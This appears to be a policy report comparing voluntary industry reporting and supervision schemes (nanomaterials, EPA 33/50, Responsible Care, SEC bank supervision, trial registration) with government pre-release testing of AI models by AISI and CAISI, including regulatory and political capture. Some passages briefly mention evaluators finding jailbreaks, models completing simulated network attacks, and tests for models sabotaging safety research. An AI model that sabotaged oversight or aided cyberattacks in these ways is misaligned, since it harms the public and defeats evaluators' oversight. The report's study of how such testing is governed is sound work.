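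Few companies responded. The department had six submissions by April 2007, and *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) reported that the department expected more. The total reached nine by October and was still nine the following May. The department's scientific advisers recommended better guidance documents, according to *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance* (Bergeson, 2007). By spring 2008 the department was helping to pay for a telephone survey of companies and researchers, according to *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008). The last count in 2008 was 11 submissions, nine from industry and two from universities.

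The American scheme, the EPA's Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, opened in January 2008 and had two parts. In the first, companies sent in information they already had. In the second, they agreed to work with the agency on new tests. The agency contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the program at over 30 meetings. By December, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, but only four companies had joined the testing part, according to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009).

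The agency then compared these submissions with two outside lists, a commercial database of nanomaterials and a think tank's inventory of consumer products. It concluded that companies had not reported about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. This figure is rough because neither list was built for this comparison, and the consumer inventory relied on manufacturers' claims that a product contained nanomaterials. But even a large error would leave most of these nanomaterials unreported.

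EPA had learned a good deal about how companies used and handled nanoscale materials, and it called its voluntary reporting program successful so far. But very few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the materials in the environment, which EPA needed to judge the risks. It also could not be sure that the participating companies had reported everything they made. EPA concluded from the testing part of the program that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials." The campaign group Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) made the same criticism of the whole program.

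The agency could at least estimate how much it was missing, because others had compiled a list of products that anyone could buy. No such list exists for the models that labs use internally, so an AI evaluator cannot make the same estimate.

France made reporting mandatory from 2013. Anyone who made, imported or distributed at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year had to declare it or risk a fine of a few thousand euros. In the first year, the French environment ministry counted more than 3,400 declarations from about 670 companies and other bodies. Comparing this with Britain's 11 submissions somewhat exaggerates the effect, because each business in a supply chain had to file its own declaration and the register covered old industrial powders such as carbon black as well as new materials. But these differences cannot explain most of such a large gap, and since the fine was small, companies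 probably responded mainly to the legal duty itself.

Data quality remained a problem with the French register. The national health and safety agency, ANSES, reviewed it in 2020 and complained that many declarations contained incomplete or unusable data. The United States also eventually made reporting mandatory. In January 2017, nine years after first asking companies to volunteer information, EPA issued a rule requiring them to report what they already knew about their nanomaterials.

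### The 33/50 program

Under an earlier program called 33/50, the EPA invited thousands of companies in 1991 to cut their releases of 17 high-priority chemicals. The program was named for its national targets, a 33 percent cut by 1992 and a 50 percent cut by 1995. The agency could measure the results because the law already required factories to report their toxic releases every year. About 1,300 companies joined. Each set its own goal, and the agency had no way to punish a company that missed it.

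The country met the 50 percent target in 1994, a year early. The agency presented this as a triumph for voluntary action, but economists have argued ever since about how much of the reduction the program caused. One reason is that the agency measured the cuts from 1988, so the total includes reductions that companies made in the three years before the program began. It also includes reductions by companies that never joined. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and other laws were already phasing them out.

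Researchers have tried to isolate the program's effect by comparing companies that joined with similar ones that did not. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) estimated that joining reduced a chemical company's releases by 28 percent between 1991 and 1993. *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) found that the participants' cuts continued a trend that had started earlier. *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found no benefit in several industries.

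*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) did find an effect and proposed a reason for it. Companies received fewer inspections after they joined, which suggests that some of them joined to get gentler treatment from the regulator. If so, the program worked partly because the same agency had powers over these companies under other laws. AISI and CAISI cannot offer companies this incentive because they do not conduct regulatory inspections.

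The program probably caused much less than the full 50 percent reduction, and in some industries it may have caused none of it. Evaluators face a similar difficulty when they claim credit for safer models, since a lab might have improved its safeguards anyway. Their claim is stronger when they can point to a particular flaw. If a lab fixes a new jailbreak the day after testers report it, it is clear without a comparison group that the report led to the fix.

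EPA closed the program after 1995, but companies still had to report their releases. Without those reports, the agency's claim that the program had succeeded would have been almost impossible to dispute.

### Responsible Care

Researchers also used the same pollution data to test an industry's promises about its own conduct. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared for their reputations and expected stricter laws. In 1988 the American industry's trade association responded by adopting Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Every member had to sign up. Companies assessed their own progress, and for more than a decade the association did not require outside verification of their reports.

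*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used reported pollution releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary scheme, with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than the norm for their line of business were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox attributed this to the lack of sanctions. A polluting company could benefit from the scheme's reputation without paying for better equipment, and the industry association did little about it.

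Members were larger and better known than other companies and may have differed in ways the study could not measure, so the result does not prove that membership made companies worse. A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), tried to correct for such differences and still estimated that members' plants raised their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent compared with similar plants owned by non-members.

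The association eventually accepted the need for verification, and in the early 2000s it replaced the old codes with a management system that outside auditors had to certify.

A company's signature is therefore poor evidence of its conduct when nobody checks. The White House Accord improves on the original Responsible Care by asking for an outside auditor from the start. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, so a signatory with weak practices could still benefit from the reputation of the stronger ones.

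### Supervising investment banks

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran the scheme that most resembles AI testing. From 2004 to 2008 it supervised five large investment banks that had agreed to participate: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The SEC already regulated their brokerage businesses, and the program also let it examine the parent companies and affiliates that no other American regulator covered. The banks sent it regular financial reports, gave it access to their records and met with its staff.

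All five banks had strong reasons to join the voluntary program. A bank that accepted supervision could use its own mathematical models, instead of the SEC's standard rule, to calculate how much capital its brokerage had to hold. Joining also protected its business in Europe, where an American bank faced significant restrictions unless it could show that a regulator at home supervised the whole group.

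High participation did not lead to effective supervision. In March 2008 Bear Stearns ran out of money within a week, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with support from the Federal Reserve. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that about 13 people monitored the banks, in teams of three, and that seven more handled inspections. The inspection office had no head. It completed no inspections in the 18 months after the SEC's chairman gave it the job.

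The monitors had nonetheless seen many of the warning signs. They knew that Bear Stearns was borrowing heavily and that its mortgage investments had exceeded its internal limits. They also knew that its risk managers were short of staff and sat so close to the traders that their independence was in doubt, and that some lacked expertise in mortgage securities. The SEC did not make the bank reduce its borrowing or its mortgage holdings.

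The SEC also did not apply some of its formal safeguards. It admitted four of the five banks before it had finished inspecting them. Its rule required outside auditors to review the banks' systems for controlling risk, but staff let the banks' internal auditors do this.

Bear Stearns met the program's capital and liquidity requirements until it collapsed, which led the inspector general to doubt the requirements. An AI model could likewise pass every agreed test and still be dangerous.

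The audit's evidence supports the conclusion that the SEC had access to important information and made little use of it. The inspector general did not claim that poor supervision caused the collapse, and the audit was not designed to find out whether it had.

In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), SEC chairman Christopher Cox said that "voluntary regulation does not work" and attributed the inspector general's main findings to the SEC's lack of legal authority over the banks' parent companies. He argued that the program had never had much influence because banks could leave whenever they liked. His staff told the inspector general that this option created tension whenever the SEC wanted to impose stricter requirements.

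Cox had an obvious interest in this explanation, since it moved the blame from his agency to Congress. A lack of legal power does not explain why the inspectors finished nothing in 18 months, but it may explain why the monitors were timid. Their only strong sanction was presumably to expel a bank from the program, which would have ended the supervision when it mattered most. AISI's staff would face the same dilemma with a lab that ignored their findings.

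Even the SEC's mandatory disclosure work suffered from delays. Bear Stearns, like other listed companies, had to file an annual report. In September 2007, seven and a half months after the bank filed, another SEC division wrote to ask for more detail on its exposure to risky mortgages. The bank was due to reply by 12 October but obtained several extensions and answered on 31 January 2008. The SEC finished reviewing the answer on 2 April, more than two weeks after the bank had collapsed. A legal duty to provide information does little to prevent stalling if officials grant every extension.

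SEC Chairman Christopher Cox ended the agency's voluntary supervision program for investment banks in September 2008. By then Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy and Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies, which put them under mandatory supervision by the Federal Reserve.

### Registering clinical trials

The most successful of the five schemes depended on private organizations that controlled something companies wanted. Drug companies had long been able to run several trials of a medicine and publish only the favorable ones. A public register makes this harder because anyone can see that a trial began and ask what happened to it. Concern grew in 2004 after reports of undisclosed safety problems with the antidepressant Paxil and the painkiller Vioxx.

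A 1997 American law already required the registration of trials that tested whether new drugs worked against serious or life-threatening conditions, and the government opened a website for registering them, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. According to a National Cancer Institute article, *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*, a government check in mid-2004 found that the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, had registered 95 percent of the trials it was required to register. The drug industry had registered only 66 percent.

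In September 2004 the editors of several leading medical journals, as the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, announced that from July 2005 they would not consider a new trial for publication unless its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. Sponsors had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way.

*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) compared the register before and after the deadline and found a large, quick effect.

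| | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All registered studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Companies registering trials | 328 | 575 |
| Trials of treatments registered by industry | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Industry trials outside the investigational drug system that the 1997 act covered | 77 | 1,348 |
| Trials of treatments registered by universities, foundations and similar bodies | 273 | 4,825 |

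The study had no comparison group, and the drug scandals and new bills in Congress were also putting pressure on companies. But registrations rose sharply in the weeks around 13 September, which suggests that the editors' deadline caused the increase. The growth in registrations of trials that the 1997 act did not cover also suggests this, because companies had no legal duty to register those trials and had hardly registered any before the editors acted.

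Many of the new entries were less informative than the totals suggest. In May, 120 of the drug company Merck's 132 entries gave no specific name for the treatment, using terms such as "investigational drug." By October, only one of its 184 entries lacked a specific name. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer improved less, with 21 percent of GlaxoSmithKline's entries and 11 percent of Pfizer's still uninformative.

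A second, optional field asked for the trial's primary outcome, the main result the researchers plan to measure. If sponsors do not name it in advance, they can look through their data afterwards and present whichever result came out best. Companies filled in the field for 76 percent of the trials they added between May and October, but Novartis did so for only 8 of 239 and Hoffmann-La Roche for none of 13. Zarin and her colleagues examined 657 completed entries from the ten largest companies. Only 31 percent gave both a specific measure and a time for taking it, and 17 percent were vague.

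*ClinicalTrials.gov Scope Expanded* (Ripple, Tse and Zarin, 2005) explained that only journal editors, not the register's staff, could decide whether an entry met the journals' condition for publication. Companies were most thorough about the information they expected an editor to check, and some left the rest blank.

The register had grown to 36,249 trials by 2007, according to *Issues in the registration of clinical trials* (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007). That year Congress extended the legal duty to register to many more trials and required sponsors to publish results, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. But *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had reported only 41 percent of results on time and that the government had not yet fined anyone. The journal editors could not fine anyone,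 but companies that wanted to publish in their journals believed the editors would reject unregistered trials.

### How the five schemes compare

| Scheme | Who stayed out | Who checked | What refusal cost | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and US nanomaterials schemes | Most producers | Officials, using what companies sent | Almost nothing | None |
| 33/50 | Most of the companies invited | Anyone, using data that the law required | Possibly more inspections | None |
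| Responsible Care before certification | Companies outside the trade association | The members themselves | Membership of the association | The association, which rarely enforced its codes |
| Investment bank supervision | None of the five large banks | About 20 SEC staff | Stricter capital rules and restrictions in Europe | The European Union |
| Trial registration from 2005 | Mainly sponsors with no plans to publish in these journals | Registry staff and journal editors | Publication in leading journals | The journal editors |

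Participation was highest where refusal had serious consequences. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and these differ in many other ways, but the pattern fits the research on pollution policy, which found that threats reduced emissions more than voluntary commitments did. The pattern also appears within the trials case, where the same companies changed their behavior within months of the editors' new condition.

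The banks' example shows that participation is a poor measure of success. European law required only that an American regulator supervise the whole group, regardless of how well, so the banks had a reason to join the program but no reason to want it to be thorough. A gatekeeper for AI that required only proof of "government testing" could have a similar effect.

Government AI testing resembles the bank program in some respects and the nanomaterials schemes in others. Most of the leading labs take part, and the evaluators run their own tests, which is a much better check than reading a company's form. But a lab that refuses faces few clear consequences, and no one makes testing a condition of selling a model. A government could do so for the models it buys.

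The journal editors also asked for something simple, a short entry on a public website that a company could complete quickly and an editor could check in minutes. Giving evaluators a model without safeguards and weeks of support from a lab's engineers takes far more resources, and a gatekeeper would find it hard to judge whether the access had been adequate. A condition like the editors' would suit a simpler demand, such as a complete register of a lab's models, tests and incidents.

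### Few labs and fast releases

Only about half a dozen American labs build the most capable AI models, whereas thousands of companies and universities run clinical trials and hundreds of companies make nanomaterials. This makes some of the earlier schemes' problems easier to solve. The British environment department needed a telephone survey to learn about the companies it was trying to reach, but AISI already knows which labs matter. Unlike anonymous nanoparticle makers, these labs also attract press attention when they skip a test, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

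On the other hand, each AI lab is much harder to replace than a single clinical trial or chemical producer. A medical journal that rejects one unregistered trial has plenty of others to publish, but a government that shut out a leading lab might lose the best available model for its hospitals or cyber defenses, and the lab knows this. Evaluators also lose much more information when a lab stays out than chemical regulators do when a producer stays out, because the regulators can often learn about the same substance from another producer.

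The small number of labs also makes it hard to tell whether voluntary testing works. Researchers studied 33/50 and Responsible Care by comparing large numbers of companies and plants over several years, and they still disagreed about 33/50. Nobody can make that kind of comparison with six labs, especially when the labs that cooperate most may also be the ones that already cared most about safety. Evaluators will have to rely on more direct evidence, such as records of which flaws they found and what the lab did about each.

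The pace of AI development is an even bigger difference. EPA held its first public meeting on a nanomaterials program in June 2005, launched the program in January 2008 and published its first findings a year later. The mandatory rule came eight years after that. Carbon nanotubes hadn't changed in the meantime, so old data kept much of its value. By contrast, Anthropic released a newer version of its Mythos model within about three months of the June 2026 export controls. If a government gave labs two years to prove that voluntary access works, as Britain did with nanomaterials, most of the evidence it collected would describe models that hardly anyone still used.

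Late penalties are also weaker when products are replaced quickly. The editors' penalty could come late because a trial often runs for years and its sponsor still wants to publish at the end. A lab earns much of a model's revenue in the months before a rival releases a better one, so a sanction that arrives a year after release may cost the lab little. The editors also required registration before the first patient enrolled. A sponsor that missed this deadline could not fix the mistake later, so it gained nothing by stalling. A condition on AI models would need a similar cutoff, requiring labs to give the evaluator the model a fixed number of days before release.

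Private gatekeepers can move faster than legislatures. The journal editors took about a year from announcing their condition to enforcing it on trials already under way. A year would be far too long to arrange the testing of a single model, but the editors had to introduce their condition only once, and it then applied to every new trial.

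## How an evaluator can be captured by industry or by its own government

The SEC's monitors knew that Bear Stearns was borrowing heavily and did little about it. Such inaction can be a sign of capture, meaning that an agency has come to serve the industry it oversees, but it can also result from weak powers, too few staff or timidity. A charge of capture therefore needs more evidence than a disappointing result.

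### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation usually benefits the industry it covers because the industry sought it. Companies want things that only a state can provide, such as subsidies and barriers to new competitors, and they offer politicians votes and money in return. The public loses, but each person loses too little to resist much.

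AISI and CAISI can offer few favors of this kind, since neither licenses AI models. A lab is more likely to want them to keep quiet about a bad result. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analyzed this kind of capture in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a legislature relies on an agency for information about a firm. The agency sometimes finds evidence that would cost the firm money if the legislature saw it. The agency can hide this evidence but cannot invent any, and the firm may reward it for keeping quiet.

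Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab would lose $10 million if an evaluator reported a weakness. Bribery is a crime, so the lab offers the testers indirect rewards, such as the prospect of a job, which are worth 20 cents to them for each dollar the lab spends. By spending up to $10 million, the lab can make silence worth as much as $2 million to them. The government could make honest reporting worth more than that, make the lab's favors less valuable, or reduce what the lab loses from a bad report. Since $2 million is about ten years' pay at the top of the ordinary federal scale, rewarding honest reporting is unlikely to be enough on its own.

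Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that scholars made the accusation too readily. They wanted anyone alleging capture to show:

1. what the public interest required, in terms specific enough for others to dispute;
2. that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted;
3. that the industry deliberately worked for this change, and plausibly caused a good part of it.

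They also treated capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the agency. Under weak capture, the agency still does more good than harm, but less good than it should.

By this standard, an evaluator that goes easy on labs only because a minister admires them is not captured by industry unless the labs caused that leniency. Political capture, in which a government steers its own evaluator, needs separate evidence.

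### Fear of losing access

AISI's wish to stay on good terms with the labs gives it a motive for going easy on them. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that this is hard to avoid, because repeated dealings between the same people and the freedom to use judgment help a regulator and a firm cooperate but also make capture easier.

It is much less clear that fear has changed what evaluators report. AISI did not name the models in its first published results, in 2024, which spared the labs some embarrassment. By 2026 it was naming them, although it still depended on the labs for access.

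The American center, CAISI, has been frank about Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, called that model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed." In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the center to study Chinese models, as Khanna (2026) pointed out in a letter to the commerce secretary. This is a simpler explanation for the center's focus on them than fear of American labs, though such fear might also lead an evaluator to concentrate on foreign ones.

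### Staff who come from the labs and go to them

Evaluators recruit from the labs because few other places train people to do this work. According to Transformer, Paul Christiano, the American center's head of AI safety, used to lead model alignment at OpenAI. AISI's Jade Leung also came from OpenAI. People also move the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year.

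Research on other agencies suggests that the prospect of an industry job can make officials either more lenient or tougher. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher, perhaps because winning hard cases showed their skill.

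AI testers are probably more like the SEC lawyers, since finding an ingenious jailbreak shows potential employers how skilled they are. This gives testers a reason to find flaws but not to publish them. A tester who hopes to work at a lab could impress it with a confidential report and still prefer a mild public one.

### The labs' methods and money

An evaluator can also adopt an industry's way of thinking without being rewarded for it. James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, called this cultural capture. He argued that regulators are more open to the views of people they identify with, admire or know socially. Testers who trained at OpenAI or Google DeepMind may share those labs' ideas about which dangers matter and what counts as a good test.

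Mehta observes that the American center has concentrated on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks since the government changed its mission in 2025. Labs' own safety policies emphasize many of the same risks, but this overlap is weak evidence of cultural capture because any government would worry about hackers and biological weapons. AISI's work on token budgets is evidence against capture, since a lab hoping for reassuring results would not have welcomed it.

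Labs do contribute money to one AISI program, the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the project in July 2025 with more than £15 million behind it. Its backers included:

- Anthropic, for which the announcement gave no sum;
- Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits;
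- public bodies in Britain and Canada, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute;
- philanthropic and private funders such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures.

OpenAI joined the project in February 2026 with a $7.5 million grant. Amazon is not a neutral donor either, because it develops its own models and is a large investor in Anthropic. Sydney Levine, one of the seven members of the project's advisory board, works at Google DeepMind.

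These contributions are probably too small and indirect to affect AISI's tests. The project funds outside researchers, with grants of up to £1 million each, and does not pay the people who test models. Even if the researchers used all of Amazon's credits in one year, the credits would equal less than 8 percent of AISI's annual budget. The more plausible risk is reputational, since ministers present the coalition as a British success and would not want a leading lab to leave it. Publishing each company's contribution would help outsiders judge this risk, but the government did not publish Anthropic's at the launch.

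### A parent department that wants investment

Both evaluators are part of departments that also promote the AI industry. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the American center to the energy, war or state department, because Commerce's mission to create economic growth could conflict with safety. When Howard Lutnick renamed the center in 2025, he promised in a Commerce Department statement that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

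Britain's science department combined the same two aims on 14 February 2025, when it renamed AISI and announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. The department said that the institute would no longer concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or any other lab asked for this narrowing, so it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's third test.

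A department that courts the industry can still be harsh towards one company. The Commerce Department formally imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Officials who want investment may be lenient towards labs they like and harsh towards others, which is closer to political capture.

### The American center in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The administration pushed him out after four days. It was then in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. The Washington Post reported that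 White House officials were concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic.

The Commerce Department gave a milder account. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), an official thanked Burns and explained only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. If Burns's background was the real objection, the center could have kept him away from decisions about Anthropic's models. Christiano had worked at the center despite his past at OpenAI.

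Officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the administration put Executive Order 14409 into effect, the Wall Street Journal reported in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes what the newspaper's unnamed sources told it. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave it. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI already did, so a dispute over responsibilities may have contributed.

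The center still publishes some assessments, although some later reports suggest it stopped completely. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, appeared on 8 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, followed two weeks later. NIST has since posted material on a third, GLM-5.3, and draft guidance for other evaluators. The halt therefore seems to apply mainly to reports on American models. Khanna also cited reports that the center no longer publishes findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan had asked it to publish them "as appropriate."

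Security is a reasonable ground for withholding some results, but not for stopping all reports on American models. A report on an unfixed flaw in a closed American model could help an attacker, while anyone can look for flaws in a model whose weights are public. But OpenAI and Anthropic use the system cards for their models to describe vulnerabilities that AISI found, so some findings can evidently be published safely. If the pause was meant to last only until the executive order took effect, it could have ended in August, when officials finished the testing framework.

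Fall resigned in July after about three months. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Fall left at a delicate moment for federal policy, and NDTV reported that the administration gave no reason. In his letter, Khanna calls Fall's departure a resignation in one place and an ousting in another. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the agency's acting director.

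Fall had little influence anyway. His office seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline, according to Transformer, but the outcome depended on a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders. A lab that can reach those advisers directly has little need to capture a small testing center.

In August the Commerce Department also weakened a rule that might have protected the center's findings. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the department's revised scientific integrity policy no longer includes commitments not to suppress, delay or alter data, or a provision for independent review of methods. The change drew attention because of a disputed Census Bureau report on noncitizen voting, but it probably also removed protection for CAISI's staff, since a similar letter from Wyden (2026) lists NIST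 among the department's scientific bodies.

Members of both parties have asked for explanations. In June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible," arguing that open findings help American researchers and companies. Khanna, a Democrat, wanted the Commerce Department to justify the directors' departures, the blocked reports and the removal of web pages about the testing agreements. In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. She said it had not produced "a single responsive document" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026).

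The evidence of political capture is strong. The government deliberately removed one director within days and stopped reports that the center had been willing to publish. The main doubt is whether secrecy served the public. The administration could largely settle this by explaining which findings it considers dangerous. The same events are weak evidence of capture by industry, because no public record shows a lab asking for the reports to be stopped, and OpenAI had called for a stronger center only a week before the news broke.

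### Moving closer to the White House

The center's reporting lines have changed too. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed the planned move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's dismissal. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press, in the report carried by ABC News, that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

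Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Cairncross's role makes this worry more concrete because he helped stop the center's reports in June. An informal arrangement also leaves few records, so outsiders would struggle to find out who had changed a report or why.

Others think, with some justification, that the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI had good testers in June but little influence over the export controls, and officials who work beside the president's advisers are more likely to be heard. Labs might also take a request for access more seriously if it came from the White House. In the bargaining model, a lab would then lose more by refusing.

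So far, there is better evidence that the center has lost independence than that it has gained influence. In November it still had no permanent director and no additional money. But both could happen together, and the center might then get deeper access to models while telling the public less about them.

Political control could also make labs less willing to cooperate. A company in a dispute with the president, as Anthropic was this spring, has reason to fear that officials will use a test result against it or pass its secrets to a rival with better connections. It might then give evaluators only enough access to avoid trouble. An evaluator can ask for more access if labs trust it to treat them equally.

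### Evidence against capture

AISI's findings are the best evidence that an evaluator can depend on labs and still report problems with their models. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found. In August 2026, AISI also published a report on models acting on the live internet, which was awkward for both the institute and the industry.

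The joint report on Kimi K3 also contains some uncomfortable findings about American models. With their safeguards switched off, the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated network attack, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. Four closed models already on the market had completed the whole attack. These findings came out six weeks after the news of the halt, in a report mainly about a Chinese competitor.

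None of this rules out weak capture. A system card is the lab's own document, and a flaw that testers found and engineers fixed reflects fairly well on the lab. A damaging report published over a lab's objections would be stronger evidence of independence, but neither AISI nor CAISI is known to have published one. The system cards that Transformer examined list no vulnerabilities found by CAISI. CAISI's smaller staff may explain this, and OpenAI did credit the center with finding flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

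### Safeguards

Fixed publication rights would address capture by both industry and government. An agreement with a lab could require the evaluator to publish a summary a set number of days after the lab receives the findings, with delays only for flaws the lab has not yet fixed. It could also let the evaluator disclose that the lab had removed something, as METR's agreement with Anthropic does. Testers would no longer have to decide each time whether to annoy a lab, so the lab would have less to gain from their goodwill. Such an agreement would not bind the evaluator's own government, but a law could require officials to publish a version of each report or tell Congress in writing why they had not.

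Cooling-off periods, which bar testers from joining a lab for some time after testing its models, make a future job less useful as a reward. They also make recruitment harder for evaluators that already pay far less than the labs. Recusal restricts staff less. Mehta proposes expert groups to respond to reports of dangerous AI behavior, with lab employees serving in rotation, subject to recusal rules. In a team of fewer than 30 people, though, recusal may remove the only person who understands the subject.

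The House science committee voted unanimously for the bill to put the American center into law, Roll Call reported. That would help protect the center from abolition, but a law that only listed its tasks would not have saved Burns's job or the reports. For that, the law would also have to limit the grounds for dismissing a director and for withholding results. The bill would require a study of moving the center out of NIST. A move might free the center from Commerce's mission to promote growth, but not from White House pressure.

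Even established bodies change their policies when the government changes. Mehta cites the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which selects American financial firms for stricter supervision. It tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed to reverse part of the change in 2026. New powers could also attract more lobbying. The draft Great American AI Act would let the center license the private organizations that audit labs, and under Stigler's theory, companies would then try much harder to influence it.

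Several funders help only if their interests differ. Five labs that all want reassuring results are little better than one, whereas the Alignment Project's mix of governments, philanthropies and companies offers some protection. Involving a second government can also make results harder to suppress. AISI shared the work on Kimi K3, so officials in Washington could not easily have suppressed the results alone. Joint tests of American models would offer the same protection if each evaluator had the right to publish without the other's consent.

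Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism, in which a public interest group receives all the information the regulator has, takes part in its negotiations with the firm, and has the same right to sue or prosecute. The right to sue would mean little for AI testing while access is voluntary, since there is no legal duty to enforce. But a few outsiders with security clearances and no income from labs could read the evaluator's full findings, compare them with what it publishes, and sit in when it negotiates access.

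Labs would object that every additional reader increases the risk of a leak, which is a good reason to keep the group small. The group could also be captured. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for its place, so that a group that grew too friendly with the industry would risk losing it. Whoever does the job needs a legal right to see the evidence. Lofgren could only ask for it, and the Commerce Department did not reply.

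## What happens when access is refused, and what can be tested without consent

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. The model has weaker safeguards than the company's public models, and Anthropic limits direct access to vetted people and organizations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

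### Britain loses access and gets it back

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had also released Claude 3 in 2024 before AISI could test it, although ITPro called Mythos 5.1 the first Anthropic model for which AISI had missed pre-release testing. But early access had become routine since Claude 3. AISI had tested pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for signs that they would sabotage safety research, and Anthropic included AISI's hacking tests in its system card for Opus 5.

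The British government responded mildly. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and that, just the week before, it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release.

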